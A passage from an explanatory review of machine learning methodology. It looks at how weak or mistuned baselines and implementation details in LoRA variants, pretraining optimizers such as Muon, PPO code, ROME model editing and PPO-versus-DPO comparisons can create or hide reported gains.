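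| Rice and colleagues | Newer algorithms make classifiers harder to fool | The length of training with the standard algorithm | Stopping early matched nearly all the newer algorithms' gains |

The adversarial-training case is the closest to AI safety, and it depended on a single hyperparameter, the length of training. With the standard algorithm, a classifier's resistance to attacks on new images peaked partway through training and then got worse. Researchers who trained to the end and reported the final model were therefore comparing their new algorithms with a weaker baseline than an earlier checkpoint would have given them.

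A baseline can also become weak through reuse, even if nobody claimed it was strong. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict how a physical system will evolve. Its creators published example scores for a few networks and disclosed that they had done little or no tuning and limited each training run to 12 hours. Later papers treated the scores as benchmarks to beat. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, then tried a few dozen settings per dataset for one of these networks, a neural operator. They kept the 12-hour limit and gave the network only one past time step, while the published versions had up to four. The tuned network still beat both published neural operators on 15 of 17 tasks, in one case cutting the error by a factor of at least 75, though on several tasks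 the scores barely changed. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving when they reached the time limit.

Pincha and colleagues tuned only this one kind of network, so they don't say which architecture is best. But a new architecture that beats the published scores may not beat a well-tuned version of the old one. McGreivy and Hakim had found a related problem in a 2024 review of machine learning for the equations of fluid flow. Most of the papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical solver had used a weak one for comparison, such as a slow solver when a faster one was available.

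### LoRA and its variants

People adapt a trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further. Updating every weight takes a great deal of memory, so many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx ,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is small. If $m$ and $n$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. At the start $B$ is zero, so the addition does nothing until training changes it.

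Researchers have proposed dozens of variants to improve on LoRA. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of the change separately, reported gains of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning, and LoFT later reported a further 40% over DoRA. Lee and colleagues checked how researchers had tuned such comparisons. They collected 54 papers from major conferences and journals and ten prominent or recent preprints. Forty-six of the 64 gave results at a single fixed learning rate, and only one searched over learning rate, batch size and rank together. Some of the papers that did tune reported only the best score, so readers can't tell whether the search range was wide enough for every method.

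They then compared nine variants with the original. They tested all ten methods by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude, and averaged three runs at each rate. When each method used its best learning rate, the most and least accurate methods differed by only 0.84 percentage points. For larger models they kept four of the variants, and the best scores differed by 0.52 points on the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 1.81 points on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

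The results for one variant, PiSSA, show what a fixed learning rate can do. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on mathematics problems with Gemma-3, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

A researcher who ran LoRA and PiSSA at a learning rate of 0.0002 would report that PiSSA wins by three points, while one who ran both at 0.00063 would report that it loses by more than one. The best scores in the sweep were 20.5 for LoRA and 20.7 for PiSSA, and the runs varied by about 0.8, so there is no real difference between the methods. Both researchers would have used identical settings for the two methods, which many readers would take as a sign of fairness.

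Lee and colleagues also offer a reason why the best learning rates differ. Suppose the loss along some direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply it curves. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t .$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ equals $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss, one step reaches the minimum. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$, every step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. A method that starts where the loss curves more sharply therefore needs a lower learning rate.

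PiSSA starts $A$ and $B$ from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix rather than from zero and random numbers. On Qwen3-0.6B, its largest curvature at the start was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. Two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature and needed a learning rate about 18 times lower. Higher curvature went with a lower best learning rate, as the curvature explanation predicts, but the two were not proportional. The explanation also covers only the variants that change the starting values. DoRA and LoFT can start with the same curvature as LoRA, and Lee and colleagues leave open how the curvature of these two variants changes during training.

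Even so, a good reply that blames the implementation needs this kind of evidence. If a critic had tested PiSSA at LoRA's best learning rate and found it worse than LoRA, a defender could measure the curvature before training and predict that a lower rate would help. The critic could then check the prediction in an afternoon.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), a separate team, reached the same overall conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks. They found that all these methods are more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters, and that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of the variants.

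In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, some variants still beat LoRA at certain ranks. DoRA was ahead by about a point on both mathematics and code at rank 8, and PiSSA edged ahead at high ranks, though it trailed by up to 1.7 points at low ones. They also note a reported gain of about 2% for LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, after a thorough search over learning rates. Some variants may also be worth using for reasons other than accuracy, such as losing less of the model's existing knowledge.

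### Coordinate descent for eleven optimizers

Almost none of the reported improvements on LoRA remained after tuning, but the record for optimizers is more complicated. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay), has long been the default for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Papers proposing replacements often claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. The speedup is usually a ratio of training data. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4 times.

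Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced many of the larger speedups claimed for new optimizers to a weak AdamW baseline. At least five papers had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. So a new optimizer could have shown a 2× speedup over this baseline without being any faster than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

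Speedups are fragile in this way because the loss falls so slowly as training gets longer. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, work through the arithmetic. If the loss $L$ depends on compute $C$ as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then for small changes

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L} .$$

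For language models, $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.05, so a setting that worsens the loss by 2% looks like a 40% difference in compute.

Wen and colleagues tuned each of eleven optimizers separately to give every one a fair chance. They used coordinate descent, which changes one hyperparameter at a time, and started from settings close to those in the paper that introduced the optimizer. For each hyperparameter, they tried every value on a grid and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. For AdamW they tuned eight, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of the warmup, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak. In one search, doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. The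 learning rate stayed at 0.008, more than ten times the value in the GPT-3 recipe.

They repeated the full search in six settings, with models of up to about 500 million parameters. This was too expensive for larger runs, so they worked out which hyperparameters needed different values at different scales and searched only over those in six further settings. For models with 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated. They fitted the best value of each sensitive hyperparameter $h$ to the model size $N$ and the amount of data $D$:

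$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta .$$

As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They don't describe a similar check for the optimizers they compared with AdamW.

Coordinate descent can stop too early when two hyperparameters need to change together. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, points out that good combinations of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal. From a point on that diagonal, changing either one alone can increase the loss even if changing both would reduce it. Coordinate descent is still far more thorough than the tuning in most of the earlier papers.

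No optimizer beat the tuned AdamW by more than 1.4×. Optimizers that, like AdamW, adjust each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2×. Only those that treat each layer's weights as a matrix, of which Muon is the best known, did clearly better, at about 1.3× on models of up to 520 million parameters. If the proposed change to a layer is $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the change in each direction, Muon applies approximately $UV^\top$, which makes the change equally strong in every direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's advantage had shrunk to about 1.1×, and it no longer scored higher on question-answering and reasoning tests, averaging 67.0 to AdamW's 67.2.

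The paper that introduced Soap, another matrix-based optimizer, reported a 1.4× speedup. Of the earlier claims, Wen and colleagues found this one closest to their own measurements. They also note that the Soap paper was one of the few with a separate search for its baseline.

The Sophia paper also tuned the learning rate of its AdamW baseline, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data fully, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under 500 million parameters. The flaw was in the code rather than the tuning, so a reader who checked only the tuning budget would have missed it.

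### What is left after tuning

Re-tuning can shrink a gain without eliminating it, and researchers can tell a small gain from none by repeating the runs. Xin did this for a version of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. The new version had a speedup of 1.52× over ordinary Muon when the two methods shared the same learning rate and weight decay settings. The speedup fell to 1.03× after Xin tuned both methods. The remaining difference was only 0.0026 bits per byte of text, but the new version did better with all four random seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.0018 to 0.0034.

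Xin's data also suggest that the other 90% of the gain came from the shared weight decay, which was too strong for both methods. The new version weakens the decay over time and applies only about 73% as much in total, so the poor setting hurt it less. If this fully explained the rest of the gain, the new version's best weight decay would be about 1/0.73, or 1.36, times ordinary Muon's. The measured ratio was 1.41, but the interval ran from 0.88 to 2.25, so this is weak confirmation. With a different learning-rate schedule, the ratio was 0.29, which none of the three hypotheses Xin had written down in advance could explain.

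The advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size, from about 10% of the untuned gap to 21%. A critic who tuned everything only at the smallest size would have dismissed something that might matter for large models. But the trend doesn't show that the advantage keeps growing, because it rests on three sizes, only one of which had more than one seed, and the largest model had just 15 million active parameters.

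Any advantage left after re-tuning also depends on whether the comparison holds training data or training time equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They fixed their analysis before opening the test data. With equal training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW was ahead by 3% to 7% on language because Muon's standard implementation spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer's own calculations, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW.

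A defender of Muon can fairly reply that faster code would change the timing result. Akhtar and colleagues cite independent work that supports this, in which Muon slowed training far less on a much larger model with eight billion parameters. Their timing result therefore applies to the code they used on small models, but the speed of the code doesn't affect their equal-data result.

They also measured how much worse each optimizer does with little tuning. With one setting drawn at random from the 23, Muon's loss, averaged over training, was expected to be 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, the figures were 0.7% and 0.1%. Someone who tries each optimizer once is therefore more likely to underrate Muon, although this depends on how wide a range of settings the team gave each one.

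### When careful studies disagree about Muon

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similarly ambitious comparison at about the same time, training some 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU hours. Like Wen and colleagues, they found that weight decay matters a great deal and that many published baselines were poor. They also re-ran a comparison in which Soap had beaten AdamW, and found that a more suitable weight decay and a few other changes could put AdamW ahead.

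But they ranked the best optimizers differently. On their largest ordinary model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, which adjust each parameter separately, clearly beat Muon. Wen and colleagues had found that MARS did worse than Muon and other matrix-based optimizers.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Small batches give noisy gradient estimates. AdEMAMix and MARS average gradients in ways that reduce this noise, so they should gain most when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in their most extensively tuned runs, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

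This explanation is reasonable, but it fits MARS badly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches, of 16,000 tokens, and improved as the batches grew. It came second with batches of 262,000 tokens, and again on the 720-million-parameter model with batches of about a million. If noise reduction explained MARS's advantage, MARS should have done best with the smallest batches. AdEMAMix fits the explanation better, but it led at large batch sizes as well as small ones.

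For the larger models, Wen and colleagues also blame the search space, and the evidence supports this. Their searches on a 520-million-parameter model generally found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models. When they tried five learning rates on a 124-million-parameter model, the stronger of their two versions of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so its best rate may have been higher. MARS performed about equally well at all five, so a range that stopped too low would have hurt Muon more than MARS. This doesn't prove that a wider search would have changed the ranking at 720 million parameters, but testing that would take little compute compared with the experiments both teams had already run.

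Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, have since shown that batch size can change rankings even when every optimizer is well tuned. They tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size, always with about 1.7 billion tokens of training data. Soap had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to a million tokens. At two million, Shampoo was first, Muon second and Soap third, although Muon had beaten Shampoo at 512,000. Batch size could therefore explain this disagreement, but the experiments don't show that it does, because they didn't include MARS or AdEMAMix.

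They also proved that no amount of tuning can rule out such reversals. Their proof compares SGD with Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature, on a simple loss where every direction $i$ has its own curvature $h_i$ and its own level of noise. Let $\theta_i$ be the distance from the optimum in that direction, $s_i$ the step size, and $\xi_i$ the random error in a gradient computed from one example. An update with batch size $B$ then gives

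$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i - s_i\left(h_i\theta_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\sqrt{B}}\right) .$$

The step size $s_i$ is $\eta$ in every direction for SGD and $\eta/h_i$ for Newton's method. Newton's method therefore approaches the optimum equally fast in all directions, but its long steps in flat directions, where $h_i$ is small, amplify the noise. With small batches the noise is large and there are many updates, so SGD's slower progress in flat directions may matter little. Speed matters more with large batches, because there are fewer updates and less noise.

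Dang and colleagues proved that for any large enough amount of data, there is a two-dimensional problem of this kind on which optimally tuned SGD beats optimally tuned Newton's method with a batch size of one, but loses to it when a single batch holds all the data. Two teams can therefore tune perfectly, reach opposite conclusions about which method is better, and both be right for the batch size they used.

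Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's speedup had fallen to 1.1× in larger models because researchers were scaling up its hyperparameters wrongly. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rates by a formula that keeps each layer's output changing by a similar amount whatever its width, and they made the weight decay inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4× over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speedup quickly disappeared when the settings were left unscaled.

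Qiu and colleagues also explain why keeping the weight decay fixed as models get wider could hurt Muon more than AdamW. In most implementations, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. AdamW's best learning rate falls as the model gets wider, so the shrinkage falls too, even with the same weight decay. Muon's best learning rate for the inner layers stays about the same, so the shrinkage becomes too strong unless the weight decay is lowered. Wen and colleagues had listed the learning rate as the only Muon hyperparameter that needed re-tuning at larger scales, a choice this argument would call into question.

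This is a strong implementation reply because it names the faulty setting and gives a reason the fault should get worse with model size. Qiu and colleagues also checked that doubling or halving their learning rates and weight decays on the larger models did not improve any of the four optimizers, including the AdamW baseline. That makes it hard to argue that they restored Muon's advantage by under-tuning AdamW.

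Some of the researchers behind the 1.1× figure have since replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20% to 30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The way researchers controlled the size of the weights therefore probably caused a good part of the decline.

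Yet the new figure can also be criticized for a weak baseline, because Hyperball works with Adam too. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a target loss, AdamW took 5,625 steps in a single run and Adam with Hyperball took 4,875. Muon took 3,325 with or without Hyperball, though its final loss was slightly lower with Hyperball. If Hyperball helps both optimizers, the fair way to measure Muon's contribution is to compare the two Hyperball versions, and on this benchmark Muon would still be well ahead.

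Together, these studies make it very likely that Muon has a real advantage when researchers measure the amount of training data used and tune for their batch size. They don't establish how large the advantage is at a given scale.

### Which claims get re-tuned

Researchers pick claims to re-tune in areas where the gains look implausible, the baselines look neglected, or a method is already known to be sensitive to its settings. Lee and colleagues, for example, give LoRA's known sensitivity to its learning rate as one reason for their study. Because the re-tuned claims aren't a random sample, these studies don't show that most claimed improvements come from weak baselines.

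Suppose 20 of 100 published gains are due to weak baselines, and a sceptical team re-tunes the baselines for the ten gains that look most doubtful. If the team chooses well, eight of the ten gains may disappear. A reader who took 80% as the failure rate for the whole field would overestimate it by a factor of four. Publication could increase the overestimate, since a study that re-tunes a baseline and confirms the original claim is less likely to attract attention.

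Literature audits cover more papers than re-tuning studies, but they count weak comparisons, which can still reach the right conclusion. For example, 46 of 64 LoRA papers used a fixed learning rate, but some of those may have picked a rate that happened to suit both methods. Similarly, a paper that beats a weak fluid solver might also have beaten a strong one. To estimate how many claims are wrong, someone would have to re-tune a random sample of them. Short of that, a field can agree on the tuning rules before anyone knows which method will win, as the AlgoPerf competition for optimizers does.

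Nearly all of these studies began with a new method that had apparently won, and tested whether the old one had been underrated. They are therefore good evidence that weak baselines are common enough to check for, including in comparisons of preference-training methods for language models. The imbalance matters for alignment and interpretability because the studies are much weaker evidence about how often a new method that lost would have won with better settings. Qiu and colleagues come closest to such a case, but Muon had already succeeded at smaller scales before they set out to explain its decline.

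## Experiments that change only the code or the settings

To show that a good idea can fail because of poor execution, researchers have to keep the idea the same, change only the code or the settings, and measure how much the score changes. Some of the clearest such experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

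### Nine details in the PPO code

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They estimate the right change from the current policy's behaviour, so the estimate becomes unreliable if one update changes the policy too much. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a cheaper refinement. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

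$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where the advantage $A$ estimates how much better the action was than expected. The clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits, so once a good action has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, PPO gains nothing by making it likelier still.

PPO earned more reward than TRPO, and researchers widely credited PPO's clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards, normalising the agent's observations and capping the size of gradients. The PPO paper barely described these changes or left them out, and the TRPO baselines lacked them.

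They had the resources to test only four of the nine in every combination: reward scaling, special starting weights, a falling learning rate, and a clipping rule for the network that predicts future reward. For each of the 16 combinations, they searched over learning rates and trained agents with five random seeds. PPO reached its highest rewards only with the first three switched on.

They then gave PPO's details to TRPO and took them away from PPO. These are the average rewards on three simulated robots, with at least 80 trained agents behind each number:

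| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker. Adding the implementation details to TRPO closed 52% of that gap, while removing them from PPO closed all of it. On Hopper, adding them to TRPO closed 90% of the gap and removing them from PPO closed 79%. On Humanoid, removing them from PPO reduced its lead by 60%, and adding them to TRPO put TRPO well ahead. The details therefore explain more than half of PPO's advantage by either measure, but no single percentage is correct, because their effect depends on the algorithm they are added to.

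TRPO's win on Humanoid is weaker evidence than it looks, because Engstrom and colleagues searched over which details to include in the improved TRPO but kept PPO's standard set, which gave TRPO a larger search space. The same caution applies to their version of PPO without clipping. It scored 831 on Humanoid and 2,371 on Hopper, close to standard PPO, but only 2,867 on Walker. Clipping may still help on some tasks, though much less than people had believed.

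The details also changed how the algorithm behaved during training. The KL divergence between successive policies kept rising when PPO ran without them, but peaked halfway through training and then fell when PPO ran with them. Every update starts with $\rho = 1$, where clipping has no effect, so the objective doesn't limit the size of the first step. The largest ratios exceeded the clipping limit with or without the details.

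The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that in PPO "the implementation is part of the algorithm". This is only a partial defense of a failed method. If the method needs nine unlisted details to work, a critic who followed the paper faithfully still tested the method as published. The defender can reasonably ask for another test, but should supply those details.

### Five libraries, one algorithm

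Differences in code can change results even when researchers believe they are running the same algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO implementations from five popular software libraries, training each one five times on 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters. With three of the libraries, half of the runs beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two. A researcher who used one of those two could have concluded that PPO was poor at Atari.

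The three good libraries also differed significantly from one another on nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the code and found three differences that could explain this. One library let games run past 108,000 frames, where the other two stopped them. When the team imposed the same limit on all three, that library's average score on the game Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, in line with the others, and the differences disappeared on three of the nine games. The other two differences were in how the libraries handled gradients. The team switched off each one and retrained, but the discrepancies remained, so they might have wrongly blamed these two as well if they had only read the code.

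The differences in six games remained unexplained. Some may be due to chance, because testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold should produce about three false alarms even if the libraries are identical. But chance can't explain the gap in Chopper Command, where two libraries averaged more than 5,500 points and the third about 900. The team told the libraries' developers about the unresolved differences.

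They also repeated an earlier study that had recommended settings for DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, but used a different library. Two of its three conclusions changed. For example, the recommended network size no longer beat a smaller one. A defender who recommends settings to a critic should therefore say which code they were tested with.

### The skill of the person tuning

Two people can get different results from the same code because one is better at finding good settings. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured this by giving 31 people the same task. Each had up to two hours to tune a small image classifier, using the same type of data, the same hardware and the same random seed. The participants did not know which network or dataset they were using, so they could not look up good settings. They controlled 15 hyperparameters, 11 of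 which had default values, and could watch each run and stop it early. The team then trained the network ten times with each person's chosen settings and measured its accuracy on test images.

Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months and 11 had more. Experience and final accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean that the more experienced person always did better. Experienced participants also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Most of them started with the optional hyperparameters at their defaults, while novices tended to change them straight away and more often described their choices as guesses. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, while 320 random settings averaged 42%.

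Differences in skill complicate the idea of an equal tuning budget. The formulas for random search are based on settings drawn at random, but an expert gets more out of fifteen trials than a novice does. Even among the experts, final accuracy differed by as much as 5%, which is more than the gaps between well-tuned LoRA variants. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend putting as much effort into tuning the baseline as into the new method.

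The study is small and covers one network on one task. People counted as experts with only nine months of experience. The team recruited novices through posters and emails but experienced people through a deep-learning course, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured general experience rather than experience with a particular method. Still, its results make it plausible that newcomers to sparse autoencoders would get worse results than the method's inventors do. A defender who blames a critic's inexperience can publish better settings for the critic to run.

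### ROME and the wrong key

A language model's answer to a factual question can go out of date, and retraining the whole model is expensive. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one fact by altering one weight matrix $W_0$ inside the model. Suppose an editor wants the model to complete "The president of the USA is" with "John Cena". Let the key $k$ be the vector that the matrix receives when the model reads the prompt, and let the value $v$ be the output that would lead the model to say "John Cena". ROME's published update is

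$$\hat{W} = W_0 + \frac{(v - W_0k)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that the matrix usually receives. Multiplying both sides by $k$ shows why it works. The fraction becomes $v - W_0k$, so $\hat{W}k = v$, and the matrix now gives the desired output for that key.

ROME worked well for single edits, but several teams found that when they made many edits in a row, one of them would suddenly wreck the model. The model would then repeat a single word and lose its ability to do other tasks. This looked like a basic limit of the method. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) noticed that the destructive edits made unusually large changes to the matrix being edited. They found no reason for this in ROME's mathematics, so they examined the code.

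The published method doesn't take its key from the bare prompt alone. It puts various random phrases in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit also works when someone words the question differently. Call this average $\bar{k}$ and the bare prompt's key $k_o$. The published equation uses $\bar{k}$ everywhere, but the code mixed the two:

$$\hat{W} = W_0 + \frac{(v - W_0k_o)\,\bar{k}^\top C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1}k_o}.$$

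The denominator is a kind of squared length when there is a single key, so it is always positive, but it can be close to zero when there are two different keys. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar{k} = (1, 0)$ and $k_o = (0.01, 1)$, the denominator is 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the update a hundred times larger.

The error was easy to miss because multiplying the faulty equation by $k_o$ still gives exactly $v$, so the model answers the bare prompt correctly. The faulty code made the new fact more likely than the old one in 99.9% of 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

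Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs, one that used the averaged key throughout and one that used the bare key throughout. They scored each version by combining three measures: whether the model gave the new fact, whether it still did so when the prompt was reworded, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same.

| Version of ROME | Score, 5,000 separate edits | Score, 5,000 edits in a row |
|---|---|---|
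| Original code | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Averaged key throughout | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Bare key throughout | 91.4 | 75.6 |

Each repair stopped the sudden collapses. If the averaged keys had caused them, only the version with bare keys should have helped. Since both versions helped, mixing the two kinds of key caused the collapses.

This is about as convincing as a reply that blames the implementation can be. A few lines of code visibly differ from the published equation, and we would expect that difference to cause the symptom, because a small denominator produces a huge update. The repair follows directly from the fault and requires no search for better settings. Gupta and colleagues also released their code. A second study, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), found that using a consistent key kept models stable.

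Even with the averaged key, the score for unrelated facts was 80.6 for separate edits but only 59.5 after 5,000 edits in a row, not far above the original code's 52.1. The changes to the matrix still grew as edits accumulated, and the model gradually got worse at other tasks. Gupta and colleagues call this "an inherent limitation of ROME". A defender of ROME could therefore blame the code for the sudden collapse, but not for the slow decline.

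*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* also found that the published method worked poorly on the facts that used to cause a collapse, even when the code followed it. The bug had hidden this problem. Using the averaged key throughout kept the model stable but often failed to insert the fact. This makes sense, because the repaired equation guarantees the right output only for $\bar{k}$, and $k_o$ is very different in these cases. Putting one of the random phrases before the question raised the success rate to 100%, but when the question was reworded, one model gave the inserted fact only 17% of the time and another 33%.

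### PPO against DPO

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$ and mark a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. One approach first trains a reward model to predict these choices. It then uses PPO, with the language model as the policy, to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

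Here $r$ is the predicted reward, and the other term is a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, normally the one it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

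where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

By early 2024, DPO was doing better than PPO on academic benchmarks, although the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academics had been running PPO badly. They started with an ordinary version of PPO and rescaled the advantages within each batch, then raised the batch size from 64 to as much as 512, then let the reference model slowly follow the model being trained.

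The table shows the effect on a dialogue task, scored by a separate reward model, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS figures are the percentages of problems solved with five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
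| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On APPS, these changes reversed the ranking. An iterative form of DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new answers, solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, more than ordinary PPO but ten percentage points less than the improved version. On dialogue, the changes made little difference. Ordinary PPO already beat DPO, which scored 0.611, so the three changes can't be the reason that PPO won.

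PPO won most of the other comparisons too. Human judges preferred PPO's dialogue answers in 45% of cases and DPO's in 29%, with the rest tied. On a safety dataset, 99.5% of PPO's answers and 95.8% of DPO's were safe, and PPO's were more helpful. On CodeContests, a harder programming test, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and DPO solved none.

That zero is suspect because Xu and colleagues responded differently to poor results from PPO and DPO. When ordinary PPO did worse on APPS than the model it started from, they looked for better settings and found them. When DPO did worse than its starting model on CodeContests and produced meaningless code, they concluded that DPO struggles with hard tasks. They did try several batch sizes, clean DPO's training data and test the iterative form, which solved 3.2%. But they kept its learning rate fixed and checked only three values of $\beta$, from 0.05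 to 0.2. In later experiments with other data, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, got the best results from DPO on models with seven and eight billion parameters at $\beta = 0.005$ and $0.003$.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. In an example with three possible answers, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the data show only that the first is better than the second. If the trained model gives the first two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, so a model that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% minimizes the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. PPO's penalty rules this out. Tuning $\beta$ therefore can't remove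 the bad solutions from DPO's loss, though the example doesn't prove that training will find them. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer wasn't in the data.

Xu and colleagues make a good case that PPO's poor results on programming tasks came from its settings. Anyone can check this by adding their three changes one at a time. Their claim that PPO is better than DPO is less secure, because they worked harder on PPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found no consistent winner. PPO's average score across eight kinds of task was higher than DPO's on one three-billion-parameter model (4.94 to 4.70) and lower on another (6.23 to 6.45).

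### DPO's many variants

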